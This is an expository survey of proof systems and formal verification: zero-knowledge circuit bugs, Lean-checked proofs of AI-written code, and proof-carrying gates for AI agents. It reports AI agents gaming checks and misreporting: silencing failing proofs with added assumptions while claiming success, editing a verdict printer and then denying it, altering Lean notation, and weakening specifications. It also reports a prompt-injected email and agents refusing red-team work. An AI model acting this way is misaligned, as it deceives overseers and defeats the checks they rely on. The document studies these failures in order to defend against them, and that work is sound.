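A circuit's equations, called constraints, must rule out every wrong execution. If a programmer omits a constraint, an honest worker's proofs still pass, so ordinary testing misses the error and only an attempt to cheat will reveal it. Stefanos Chaliasos and colleagues surveyed 141 known vulnerabilities in SNARK systems in 2024 and found that missing constraints caused about 96% of those in circuits.

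In June 2025 the zkVM developer RISC Zero disclosed a missing constraint in its circuit for instructions that use three registers, such as division. A dishonest worker could make the circuit treat the first input as equal to the second. If a program divided 12 by 3, the worker could prove that the answer was 1, as if it had divided 3 by 3. The flaw affected any program that used these instructions. RISC Zero fixed it by adding the constraint.

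A worse flaw emerged a year later, again in Zcash. Since May 2022, its newest hidden pool, Orchard, had used a circuit that multiplied points on an elliptic curve. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-ww9q-8r59-xv46* (2026) rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity and traces it to a missing *copy constraint*, a rule that the value in one place must equal the value in another. PLONK's wiring check enforces rules of this kind. Without this one, a worker could multiply a point other than the intended one and still pass the check.

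Hornby found a counterfeiting flaw in Zcash on 29 May 2026 using Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8, released the day before (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, 2026, *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability*). With the model's help, he wrote a complete exploit and tested it on a private copy of the network, where it created unlimited counterfeit coins. Zcash's developers repaired the live network within four days.

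The repair stopped future forgeries, but nobody can prove that none occurred in the previous four years. Because the proofs are zero-knowledge, a counterfeit coin looks the same as a real one. Wilcox and colleagues think an earlier attack unlikely, since the flaw had escaped many expert reviewers, but they say users should not have to rely on this judgement. They propose moving all the money to a new pool and counting it as it leaves the old one, so that no more can come out than honestly went in. This would protect the total supply, but if counterfeits exist, the last honest owners to move their coins could be unable to withdraw them because the limit had been reached. In June, two consultants from zkSecurity (2026) spent a week reviewing the circuit and its supporting code, and the organization that had hired Hornby announced a project to verify the circuit formally.

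### A valid proof about a faulty program

In spring 2026 Google's Quantum AI group announced a more efficient *quantum circuit* (a sequence of operations for a quantum computer) for a central step in breaking elliptic-curve cryptography. The group concluded that the first capable quantum computers could break a key in as little as nine minutes. To prevent misuse, it published a zero-knowledge proof of its claim instead of the circuit itself.

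The proof was about an ordinary Rust program that takes a quantum circuit as private input, simulates it on 9,024 random test cases, and stops with an error if any answer is wrong. The program also counts the circuit's operations, its *qubits* (a quantum computer's memory cells) and its *Toffoli gates*, which are especially hard to run on quantum hardware. Google used SP1 to prove that the program had run without an error and had reported particular limits on these counts.

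Two weeks later a security company published a proof of much better numbers, which Google's own checking software accepted. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* compares the results:

| | Google, fewest gates | Google, fewest qubits | Trail of Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total operations | 17,000,000 | 17,000,000 | 8,300,000 |
| Qubits | 1,425 | 1,175 | 1,164 |
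| Toffoli gates | 2,100,000 | 2,700,000 | 0 |

Trail of Bits had made no advance in quantum computing. Its circuit used about 6 million Toffoli gates, but Google's program failed to count them. The program did not check that its private input was well formed, so a malformed circuit could run gates that were not counted. Google presumably left out the check because each extra check means that proving a run takes more computation. The simulator also accepted operations that erase information, which a quantum circuit of this kind cannot do. Google corrected the program, and its scientific claim still stands. Trail of Bits found the faults only because Google had published the program and clear instructions for running it.

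No part of SP1 or its proof system failed here. The proof established that Google's program, given some input, had reported those numbers. That statement was true, but a reader would take it to mean something else. In the RISC Zero case, the accepted statement could itself be false, because the program would never have produced the output in the proof. Rerunning the program on the same input would have exposed a false division in the RISC Zero case at once, but here it would have reproduced the zero in the Toffoli column.

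The difference also affects the repair. When a zkVM is unsound, every proof it has ever produced becomes doubtful, and its developers have to fix it for everyone. When the program is faulty, only proofs about that program lose their value, and a better proof system would not help. (Orchard falls in between. The proof system correctly enforced all the equations it was given, but the equations did not express the rules of the currency.)

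### AI and the hardness assumptions

The quantum computers Google envisions would break the elliptic-curve cryptography behind Groth16 and PLONK, so an attacker who had one could forge the kind of short proof Google used for its own claim. STARKs rely on hash functions instead, but many use functions designed to take very little computation to prove, which cryptographers have studied for far less time than older ones such as SHA-3.

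AI systems have begun to find cryptographic weaknesses that specialists missed. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) reports two attacks found with the model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme intended to withstand quantum computers. The other is a new attack on AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data, but it works only on versions with fewer rounds of scrambling than the full cipher. Neither attack affects any system in use.

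Outsiders can easily check the first result. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the attack runs in a few hours on a weaker version of HAWK, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the key. A claim to have made an infeasible attack somewhat faster is harder to test because nobody can run the attack to the end. A Lean proof can help, but experts still have to confirm that it proves the right theorem.

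A broken cryptographic assumption does less harm to old proofs than to old secrets. A spy can store an encrypted message today and read it once the assumption is broken, but a proof that a client checked while nobody could forge one remains good evidence. The greater danger is an attack that its discoverer keeps secret, because clients would unknowingly go on accepting forged proofs. Clients can reduce this risk by requiring two proofs that depend on different assumptions, though this means more work for the worker. No such discovery would affect Freivalds's check or the interactive version of the layer-by-layer protocol, which are sound even against a worker with unlimited computing power.

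### Proofs about the proof systems

Testing rarely finds missing constraints, so researchers have tried to prove that the circuits are correct, using the method of the first proof-carrying code. The earliest substantial attempt was PinocchioQ, which Fournet, Keller and Laporte built in 2016 and described in *A Certified Compiler for Verifiable Computing*. It translates C programs into Pinocchio's quadratic equations. A proof checked by the proof assistant Coq shows that if some set of wire values passes Pinocchio's divisibility test, then the C program has a correct execution with the same inputs and outputs.

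In one of their examples, a program adds 1,422,342,341 and 2,872,624,958 and requires that the result differ from 3. The sum is $2^{32}+3$, which a 32-bit processor stores as 3, so the program should fail. Pinocchio's field is much larger, so the sum does not wrap around and remains different from 3. A compiler that only compared field elements would therefore let a worker prove that the program had succeeded. PinocchioQ prevents this by tracking the possible range of every value. While working on the proof, Fournet and colleagues found that early versions of Geppetto, a successor to Pinocchio, had this kind of fault.

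The certified compiler produced about as many equations as Geppetto did, so proving took about as long, but compiling was slower. For a program that hashes a 159-byte message with SHA-1, compiling took nearly 19 seconds, producing a proof took 50 seconds and checking it took 11 milliseconds. The theorem does not cover Pinocchio's cryptography or its elliptic-curve code, and it applies only to programs whose behaviour the C standard fully defines. It also does not show that the program does what its author wanted, so it would not have helped Google.

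Formal verification is more useful for a zkVM, because one circuit serves every program. In May 2025, Nethermind's *Proof-of-Concept Formal Verification of SP1 zk chips* described a tool that copies SP1's equations into Lean. It also included a proof that the equations for addition enforce 32-bit addition. In October, Nethermind and Succinct announced that they had verified all 62 core instructions of a newer version, SP1 Hypercube, against the official RISC-V specification.

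Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, published by the Ethereum Foundation, examined what the Lean files actually prove. A typical theorem concerns one row of the execution trace. If the row satisfies the equations and matches the processor's state before the instruction, then the new state is the one that the specification requires. Gunton found complete and correct theorems for 51 of the 62 instructions:

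| Instructions | Claimed | Proved | What was wrong with the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and logic | 41 | 40 | one theorem with contradictory assumptions |
| Jumps and branches | 10 | 7 | two had no theorem, one excluded valid inputs |
| Memory | 11 | 4 | six unfinished proofs, one instruction with no theorem |

The theorem with contradictory assumptions resulted from a copying mistake. It assumed that the same trace entry was both 0 and 1. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean accepted the proof even though it established nothing about the instruction. The instruction's equations turned out to be correct. Four of the unfinished theorems also had the wrong specification, comparing instructions that load two or four bytes with the rule for loading one. An AI agent found both kinds of error when Alex Hicks had it list every theorem's goal and assumptions and judge whether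 they were reasonable.

The proofs also rest on four axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Two are that certain optional features are switched off. One of these features is SP1's own memory protection. When it is on, the equations that the theorems cover no longer force every instruction to come from the loaded program. The other two axioms are that a standard permission check always succeeds, which should be true for SP1 but took too much computation for Lean to confirm. The verifiers also assumed that memory behaves consistently, that certain lookup tables are correct, and that the connections between different parts of the circuit work. The theorems therefore do not yet prove that a whole run is correct.

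Gunton's team found an actual bug by running the standard tests for RISC-V processors, a much older method. One jump instruction adds two numbers to get an address and should then set the last binary digit to 0, so that 1,001 becomes 1,000. SP1 left out the last step and rejected 1,001 because it is not a multiple of 4. An honest worker could therefore be unable to prove a valid program, which is a failure of completeness rather than soundness. The bug would not have let anyone forge a proof, but an attacker might have used it to stop a service from producing proofs. The Lean theorem did not rule out the bug because one of its assumptions was that the sum was a multiple of 4. Succinct corrected the instruction in its next release.

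AI is reducing some of the work of verifying these systems. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, translated production code into Lean and verified parts of RISC Zero and of Plonky3, the software library that both RISC Zero and SP1 use. The verified parts included the folding step of FRI and the check of a path through a hash tree. An AI prover called Aleph completed two proofs about how far each round of FRI may fold. Lean checks every proof, so a mistake by the AI cannot make a false theorem pass. People still had to write the specifications and find the loop invariants, a task that Necula and Lee called the main obstacle in 1996.

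## Proofs about code written by AI, 2025 to 2026

Writing proofs kept proof-carrying code out of general use and took up most of the effort on seL4. Language models can now do much of that work. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, pointed out that their mistakes hardly matter here, because the proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. Kleppmann also expected more demand for proofs, because a client could ask an AI to prove that the code it wrote is correct instead of having people review it.

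### Lean's kernel

Many of these proofs are in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. As in LF, which Necula and Lee used, a proof in Lean is an object whose type is the statement it proves. For example, a proof of "if A and B, then B and A" is a function that receives a pair (a, b), where a is a proof of A and b is a proof of B, and returns the pair (b, a). Lean's *kernel*, the small program that checks finished proofs, accepts this proof because the returned pair has type "B and A". If a language model had written a function that returned (a, b), the pair would have type "A and B", and the kernel would reject the proof.

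People and models rarely write such objects directly. They use *tactics*, commands such as "simplify" or "use induction", which may search for a long time and may contain bugs. But a tactic has to give its result to the kernel as an explicit object, so the kernel rejects a faulty proof whether the error came from the tactic or from the model's reasoning. The client has to trust the kernel and understand the statement, but doesn't need to read the proof or know who wrote it.

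Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, notes two practical exceptions to the rule that only a proof's existence matters. Someone has to repair the proof whenever the code changes, and a complicated proof can use up the checker's memory. Langley suggests that models could do much of the repair work, and found in limited tests that they could keep proofs from running the checker out of memory.

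To try this out, Langley built a decompressor in Lean for Zstandard, a popular compression format. Part of the format is a machine that moves between numbered states. Each state stands for a symbol and specifies how many bits to read and what number to add to them to get the next state. In Langley's example with 16 states, the symbol D has only one state, which must read four bits so that it can lead to any of the 16. B has five states. Three of them read two bits and lead to four states each, and two read one bit and lead to two states each. Together they lead to 3 · 4 + 2 · 2 = 16 states without overlap, so exactly one B state leads to each next state. In most languages, a rule like this would appear in a comment at best, but in Lean the programmer can state it as a theorem and ask a model to prove it.

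### From single steps to whole programs

Models got much better at proving code correct within about a year. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an early stage, when Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code could complete many hard proof steps but needed an expert to manage the project. In July 2025 the blockchain developer Category Labs spent four person-weeks using the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq) to prove by hand that any transaction its system accepts can pay its fees. Category Labs later wrote in *finding bugs that frontier models miss* that it would not be surprised if agents could by then do more than 95% of that proof.

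In September 2026 Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that the work took 11 days and produced 13 million lines of Lean, including 29,500 intermediate theorems. Mathematicians needed months to check Andrew Wiles's original 129-page proof. To check the new one, a reader only has to confirm that the theorem stated in Lean is Fermat's, which is that no positive whole numbers a, b, c and n satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is above 2.

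Few programs have such a short specification. In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, avoided this problem by turning existing tests into theorems. Google's OSS-Fuzz project tests open-source libraries by *fuzzing*, which means running them on huge numbers of random or altered inputs and watching for crashes. Each test program, called an *entry point*, passes the input to a library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved that for 239 entry points in 123 libraries, no input under 64 megabytes can cause a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmer wrote into the code). The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of them.

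*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) describes proofs that average nearly 1.5 million lines per library. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) adds that Claude found bugs in the libraries that had gone undetected for years.

The theorems cover only the code that these entry points can reach. They also don't require correct output, so an image library that turned every photograph black could satisfy them. They apply to programs compiled for RISC-V processors with a small C library called musl and run on a model of Linux. Most people run these libraries on other processors, with a different C library, glibc. The proofs are still good evidence about those versions, because a bug in the source code would usually show up on RISC-V too, but they don't cover bugs in another compiler or in glibc.

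The security company Zellic and its partner V12 are working on that gap. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the two believe is the first published proof about a complete run of a glibc program on x86, the type of processor in most servers. The work is harder on x86 because glibc chooses optimized machine code to suit the processor. Its text-comparison function has 316 instructions and 45 jumps on the processor that Zellic used, while musl's version for RISC-V has 14 instructions and 4 jumps. glibc also calls this function before the program's own code starts, so even a proof about a trivial program must cover it.

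The theorem states that every run that reaches the program's main function ends in a specified way. A run may still crash during glibc's start-up, but the theorem limits what it can output before the crash. The proof relies on one processor model and assumes that Linux does not refuse requests for memory and that nothing outside the program interferes with it. Experts guided the AI models, and this first release came about six weeks after the project started.

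A proof about machine code can also establish more than the absence of crashes. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google's agents proved security properties of libsignal, the code behind the messaging app Signal. One is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages. The proofs are about 6.5 million lines of Lean. They rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and a description of how the processor works.

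### The attack on lean-zip

What happens when someone attacks a program that has a proof? Ten AI agents had built lean-zip, a Lean implementation of the compression format zlib, and proved it correct without human help. One of its main theorems covers all data d below one gigabyte and every compression level ℓ:

$$\text{decompress}(\text{compress}(d,\ell))=d.$$

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports an experiment in which another AI agent, also a Claude model, attacked lean-zip. The experimenter first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not give up early on code it believed to be perfect. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, with nearly 106 million runs in total, and wrote 48 malicious files based on known weaknesses in other zlib software.

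It found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, which is remarkable, since such errors have troubled zlib software written in C for decades. But it did find two bugs:

- **A crash in the archive reader.** A file of 156 bytes can claim to contain several exabytes of data. lean-zip believed the claim, asked for that much memory and crashed. The agents who wrote lean-zip had proved theorems about compression and decompression, but none about the part that reads archives.
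- **A buffer overflow in Lean's runtime.** The runtime is the supporting code, written in C++, that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, it reserves 24 + n. If n is $2^{64}-1$, the sum wraps around to 23, and the program then tries to read an enormous amount of data into a space of 23 bytes.

Both faults were outside the proved part. The first was in code that no theorem covered. The second was in the trusted base and affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time. A proof about a finished binary would also have to cover the runtime, which is one reason for Anthropic, Zellic and Google to work at the binary level.

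The write-up compares this with a 2011 experiment in which researchers tested CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness. They found bugs in its unproved front end but none in the optimization steps the proof covered.

### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

A file can also pass Lean's checks without proving what it appears to prove. Sonny's *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not* collects seven tiny files that all build. One is a valid proof that 2 + 2 = 4, five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and the last appears to prove that 1 is prime.

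| What is wrong with the file | How a client can catch it |
|---|---|
| The statement is about a number system with only one number, where all sums are equal | read the statement |
| The file gives the plus sign another meaning | read the definitions |
| The definition of "prime" does not exclude 1 | read the definitions |
| The file adds the false claim as an axiom | list the axioms |
| The proof is unfinished and has a placeholder | list the axioms |
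| A setting made Lean skip the kernel's check | recheck the proof with a separate program |

Software can catch the last three. Lean has a command that lists the axioms behind a theorem, and a strict client can refuse any axiom not on a short approved list. Sonny rechecked the file with Lean's own separate checker and with nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust, and both rejected it.

The first three files passed every automatic check, including the independent kernel, because their theorems are true. In a system with only one number, 2 + 2 does equal 5. The kernel cannot check whether the definitions match the ordinary arithmetic a reader expects, so someone has to read the statement and every definition it uses. This is easy for a file of a few lines, but a statement about a real program can depend on thousands of lines of definitions, and one wrong definition may make the statement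 worthless.

A specification can also be correct as far as it goes and leave out something that nobody thought to write down. In one reported case, a coding agent whose task was to speed up a database did so by no longer storing the data. If the specification demanded only fast, well-formed replies, the agent could have proved that its version complied. The missing requirement is that the database must return what someone stored in it earlier. The theorem about lean-zip has a similar gap, because a "compressor" that returns its input unchanged would satisfy it. (lean-zip does compress, but this theorem does not require it to.)

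### Frozen specifications

Omissions may be oversights, but an AI agent that has to get a proof accepted also has a reason to make the statement easier to prove. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) cites a coding agent that silenced failing proof steps by adding an assumption and then reported success. He designed his own system, which he calls a farm, on the assumption that any agent may be wrong or may act like an adversary rewarded for passing. Such an agent could weaken a specification until it means nothing, hide an unproved assumption, edit the tests, or falsely report success.

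The farm produces checkers for *solvers*, programs that decide whether a logical formula can be true. Many software verification tools depend on solvers. Verus, for example, checks Rust programs by using the solver z3 to determine whether a counterexample exists. If z3 returns "unsatisfiable", meaning that none exists, Verus accepts the program. But z3 is very large, and researchers have found dozens of bugs in it that can make this answer wrong. The answer alone also gives the client nothing to inspect.

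The remedy is to have the solver supply a certificate. Suppose a formula has four conditions:

1. x or y is true.
2. x is true or y is false.
3. x is false or y is true.
4. x is false or y is false.

No choice of x and y meets all four conditions, and the certificate shows this in two steps. The first step uses conditions 1 and 2 to show that x must be true, because if x were false, condition 1 would make y true and condition 2 would make it false. The second step uses this result with conditions 3 and 4, which now contradict each other because one requires y to be true and the other requires it to be false. Each step lists the conditions it uses, so the checker does not have to search for them, which keeps the checker simple enough to prove correct.

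In Philipp's farm, AI agents (mostly Claude Opus 5.5) write all the code and all the proofs. A person decides what to build and reviews the specifications, but nobody reads the rest. Several rules are meant to make this safe:

- After review, the specification is *frozen*. The software environment refuses any change to it by the agents who work on the implementation. An agent who finds the specification unworkable can only report the problem.
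- Most kinds of certificate have two checkers, which separate agents write and which different tools prove correct.
- A *trust manifest* lists the trusted base, including each unproved assumption. A tool compares the list with the code and stops on any difference.
- An agent's evidence about its own work does not count. Another agent repeats every test from a clean start.

The farm certified all 3,726 answers that z3 gave while Verus was verifying 20 programs. This took about 22 minutes on a laptop, slightly less than Verus had needed. The programs were the three checkers and 17 small examples from Philipp's own work, so this result does not predict how well the method would work on other people's code. The checkers also exposed errors in existing tools. For example, the popular proof checker drat-trim read −010 as −8, because a leading zero marks a base-8 number in some programming languages.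 It therefore accepted an invalid proof that a satisfiable formula was unsatisfiable.

Philipp then attacked the farm with a fixed set of planted defects:

| Attack | Defects planted | Accepted at first | Accepted after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| False certificate | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Error in translating a program for the solver | 39 | 0 | 0 |
| Change to a frozen specification | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Hidden unproved assumption | 4 | 2 | 0 |
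| Test that tests nothing | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Change to the code that prints the verdict | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The proved checkers stopped every false certificate. All the failures were in the ordinary software around them. For example, the environment blocked agents from changing a frozen specification with the editing tool, but not with a shell command. The results in the last column are weaker evidence of security than they appear, because Philipp wrote the repairs for these same attacks. The guards also run under the agents' own user account, so a determined agent might still disable them.

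Philipp first planned to use AI agents as attackers, but their safety training made them refuse or stop. Before that, one agent had changed the function that prints the verdict and then reported that it had created nothing. Philipp cannot tell whether the agents' other false reports were honest errors or attempts to cheat, and the farm treats both the same way.

Freezing a specification prevents changes to it but does not ensure that it is right. One frozen specification requires only that the formula be unsatisfiable whenever the checker accepts a certificate. A checker could meet that requirement while secretly copying its input to an outsider, or while rejecting valid certificates that contain a hidden signal. Only a person who notices what the specification leaves out can prevent this.

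### The specification bottleneck

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that now that AI can write proofs, the bottleneck is deciding what to prove and how to model the program. They mention an Anthropic engineer who had Opus 5.5 translate the code of a software toolkit into Lean and got 16 bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They agree that the bugs were real but argue that finding them doesn't show that the code is correct, since a proof covers only its own model and specification. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells this kind of expertise, so they have an interest in the claim, but others report the same experience. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, most of the human work went into the statements and definitions, which people reviewed over dozens of rounds. For a full cryptographic protocol, reviewers can have to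 audit a thousand lines of Lean.

The bottleneck is smaller than it was, though. Succinct's reviewers still found this much easier than checking every argument in the original paper by hand. The Signal project has about 250 lines of proof for every line that people have to trust. The 123 libraries hardly had a bottleneck, because "does not crash" means much the same for every program and the tests already existed. For such general properties, the hard part is still the proofs and the models of processors and operating systems, as Zellic's work shows. The claim fits best where a property is specific to one program, such as what a database must remember.

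Sometimes a specification can be derived from a published standard. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how the company derives Lean specifications for its cryptographic library this way. Philipp notes that some of these proofs also rely on Lean's compiler, so the trusted base includes more than the kernel. Standards can also be wrong. While building the farm, the agents found that one definition in the standard language for solvers had a misplaced bracket, and that another, read literally, disagreed with z3 on 12,867 inputs.

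Where no specification exists, AI can draft one from the code. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) used Opus 5.5 to translate functions from CPython, the program that runs most Python code, into Lean line by line. Python has no precise written definition, so they tested each translation against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. A second agent then had to approve the result. The agents have finished 4,071 functions, about 16% of CPython, and the work has led to 418 bug reports. About 55 of these bugs can crash Python or corrupt its memory. A faithful translation includes the program's mistakes, so somebody still has to decide what the program should do.

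AI can also help people review specifications. Claude sped up the work of Succinct's reviewers by making a document that showed the Lean statements next to their English versions. In the Signal project, an agent drafted the specifications under human guidance. Philipp had other agents search each specification for counterexamples. One specification, which describes the language that Verus uses internally, failed four of its six reviews, although the farm's own tests had all passed each time. In the fourth review, an agent built an example in which the farm certified a false result.

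This is good evidence that a fresh AI reviewer finds errors that the first one missed. It is weaker evidence that few errors remain, because all of Philipp's agents came from one family of models and may miss the same errors. Checking a proof with two different kernels can expose a mistake in either one, but no comparable check exists for a specification. Philipp suggests using a second model family for some of the reviews, but still leaves it to a person to judge whether a specification says what its owner meant.

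## Proofs attached to the actions of AI agents, 2026

In proof-carrying code, the proof covers every run of a program because the client has the whole program before it starts. An AI agent that books trips or pays invoices chooses each step after reading the result of the last one. A malicious web page or email can also redirect it, an attack called *prompt injection*. Nobody can write down the agent's behaviour in advance, so there is no program to prove safe.

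Several recent designs attach a proof to each action an AI agent takes. The agent acts through *tool calls*, which are requests to run an operation such as sending an email. It submits each call with a proof that the call satisfies an agreed rule, and a gate outside the agent checks the proof before anything runs. *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents* (Tagliabue and Greco, 2025) applies the idea to untrusted agents that repair data pipelines. *I've never seen anything scarier than an LLM with tool calls* (Meijer, 2026) argues that agents should submit whole plans with machine-checkable safety proofs. The design with the most developed theory requires a separate proof for each call.

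### A travel contract

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, imagine a family that hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The family cannot inspect this agent, which may favour hotels that pay the agency a commission. So the two sides sign a formal contract with three clauses that must hold at every moment:

$$\text{spent}\le 2000\;\wedge\;\text{disclosed}\subseteq\{\text{consulate}\}\;\wedge\;\forall (h,n,m)\in\text{booked}:\ \text{rating}(h)\ge 7.$$

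The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, fees included. It may send the passport only to approved recipients, and here the consulate is the only one. Each booking consists of a hotel h, a night n and an amount m, and the hotel must have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

No formula can determine whether a hotel is good, so the contract uses an *expert*, a language model that rates hotels from photos and reviews using a fixed prompt. The contract treats the model's recorded rating as the truth.

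The contract also sets a goal of a granted visa and confirmed bookings for nights 1, 2 and 3. Once the agent proves it has reached the goal, the agency receives a 300-euro deposit without further approval from the family. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the deposit back.

The gate is a program called the Airlock. It holds the passport and the deposit, and it runs the agency's agent in a sandbox where the contract's tools are the only way to act on the outside world. The agent sees a *view* of the records, which includes the bookings, spending, ratings and downloaded messages but not the contents of the passport.

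### How the Airlock checks a call

Each tool comes with a model of its effects, which covers every state the records might pass through during a call, including after errors and outside changes. When the agent requests a call, the Airlock uses this model to form the statement that the agent has to prove. If C stands for the clauses, v for the agent's view and D(s, s′) for "the call can lead from state s to state s′", the statement is

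$$\forall s:\ \bigl(\text{View}(s)=v\wedge C(s)\bigr)\Rightarrow\bigl(\exists s':D(s,s')\bigr)\wedge\bigl(\forall s':D(s,s')\Rightarrow C(s')\bigr).$$

In other words, every possible outcome must satisfy the clauses, regardless of what the agent cannot see. The middle condition requires the model to allow at least one outcome. Without it, a call that the model did not cover would pass automatically, because there would be no outcomes to violate the clauses.

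Suppose the agent has spent nothing, and the expert has rated Hotel Aurora 8. The agent asks to book Aurora for one night at 900 euros. If the hotel refuses, there is no new booking. If it accepts, spending rises to at most 900 euros, and the new booking has a rating above 7. The passport stays where it is in both cases. A short Lean script proves the statement by going through the cases, and the Airlock makes the booking.

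Before this, the agent had tried to book Hotel Belvedere, the agency's partner, for 260 euros. The price was well within the budget, but Belvedere had no rating, so the statement was false and no proof could pass. The Airlock ran nothing and reported that no qualifying rating was on record. The agent then asked the expert for a rating and got a 5. When it asked again, it got the recorded 5.

Later the agent downloads an email with instructions to send the passport to a different address, and it tries to follow them. The Airlock rejects this call too, because the address is not in the approved set. The Airlock can block both calls without recognizing the email as an attack or the attempt to book Belvedere as self-dealing.

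As in Necula and Lee's scheme, the client's side must itself form the statement to be proved. The Airlock can build it directly in the language of Lean's kernel, where nothing in the agent's file can change its meaning. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a case of the attack this prevents, in which AI agents changed the notation in a Lean submission system so that their proofs were valid but established something trivial.

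Many existing gates instead enforce fixed permissions. A cap of 600 euros a night would keep a three-night trip within 2,000 euros, but it would forbid a first night at 900 euros even if the other two cost 500 each. With proofs, the agent can divide the budget in any way that stays within the total, but it must find a proof for every call.

### Between calls

The world keeps changing while the agent looks for a proof, so the Airlock repeatedly runs its own *control step*, in which it can wait, correct a problem or end the contract. In the travel example, the Airlock waits unless the consulate refuses the visa or the deadline is near.

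Another of Ciliberto and colleagues' examples, an agent that rents cloud computers, needs more care. Suppose the budget is 100 euros, the running jobs cost up to 2 euros a minute, and stopping them takes up to 5 minutes, so the Airlock must always keep 10 euros in reserve for stopping. If it checks every minute, it can let the jobs run when the bill is 88 euros, because a minute later the bill will be at most 90. At 90 it has to stop the jobs, and the final bill is then at most 100.

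The agent's view may be out of date by the time a call runs. Each request therefore specifies the view it relies on and the number of control steps that may pass before the call runs. The proof must cover every state that could arise in that time. Allowing more steps gives the agent longer to find a proof but usually makes the statement harder to prove. If the steps run out before the call runs, the agent has to make a new request.

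### Who answers for the trusted parts

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold throughout the contract, whatever the agent does, and they provide a Lean-checked version of the theory. They report no experiments with AI models, and therefore no success rates or overhead measurements.

The theorem also depends on assumptions about everything except the agent, and the parties have to decide who answers for each one. Payments show how this works. The Airlock keeps a ledger, and before each payment it reserves the full amount there. Only then does it ask the payment company for a single-use card with that limit. The budget holds because

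$$\text{amount charged}\;\le\;\text{card limit}\;\le\;\text{amount reserved}.$$

The payment company is responsible for the first inequality, since it must refuse any charge above the limit, including fees. The second depends on the Airlock's software, which its developers can prove correct, and on the Airlock's operator, who must keep anyone else from using the account. The family and the agency are responsible for choosing the budget.

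For each assumption, the parties record whether they have a proof, a named party who takes responsibility, tests or monitoring that reduce the risk, or only a decision to accept the risk. They can also agree on compensation from deposits or insurance, though Ciliberto and colleagues do not specify the details.

An Airlock's host should be someone both sides trust. Ciliberto and colleagues write that anyone may host one, because both sides can use hardware attestation to check which software is running, but the 2025 attacks on attestation make that check less reliable.

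### Certificates that can hide private data

Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes replacing the logical proof with a succinct cryptographic one. A compiler first turns the rule into an expression that equals 0 if the rule holds and is positive if it does not. "a = b" becomes (a − b)², "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. Suppose an agent may pay only supplier 7 or supplier 9, and the total must equal the price plus the fee. With p for the supplier, t for the total, c for the price and f for the fee, the rule becomes

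$$(p-7)^2(p-9)^2+(t-c-f)^2=0.$$

A payment of 500 euros to supplier 9, for a price of 480 and a fee of 20, gives 0. The same payment to supplier 8 gives 1, so it breaks the rule. (This encoding needs ordinary whole numbers, whose squares are never negative. Modulo 5, 1² + 2² is 0, so systems that use finite fields need a different encoding. Spending limits also need separate range checks.)

The agent then proves that it has values for which the expression is 0, and it can keep some of them private. For example, a company's agent could prove that the company's account covers a payment without revealing the balance. However, the proof shows only that some balance satisfies the rule, and the agent could have invented that balance. So the rule must also require something like the bank's signature on the balance, just as the electricity bill in Parno's example relied on signed meter readings.

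The certificate identifies the rule, the action, the public data and the key for checking the proof, so any recipient who has approved that rule and key can check the proof. Unlike Ciliberto and colleagues, Gabbay does not model what an action might cause, so whoever writes the rule has to take the consequences into account. The paper gives the mathematics but no implementation or timings. The compiler would have to be trusted, because a constraint missing from its output could let forbidden actions through.

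### A record that others can replay

*Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) uses "proof" to mean a signed record of what an agent did. The design has four components. A planner, such as a language model, proposes actions. A Gateway allows or denies them under a contract that lists the agent's permissions. An Effector carries out allowed actions and is the only component with the credentials to do so. A Recorder signs each event and links it to the previous one with a hash.

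Suppose an agent has permission only to look up share prices. If it tries to place an order, the Gateway denies the request, and a record that contains any effect of that request is invalid. If someone later replaces the prices in the record, the hashes no longer match.

The record includes the software versions, random seeds and replies from outside sources that a replay needs. If those replies include prices, an auditor who reruns the task can see what the agent did with the prices, but not whether they were correct. The replay guarantee holds only if the same inputs always produce the same result, so if the auditor reruns a language model, its operator has to make inference reproducible.

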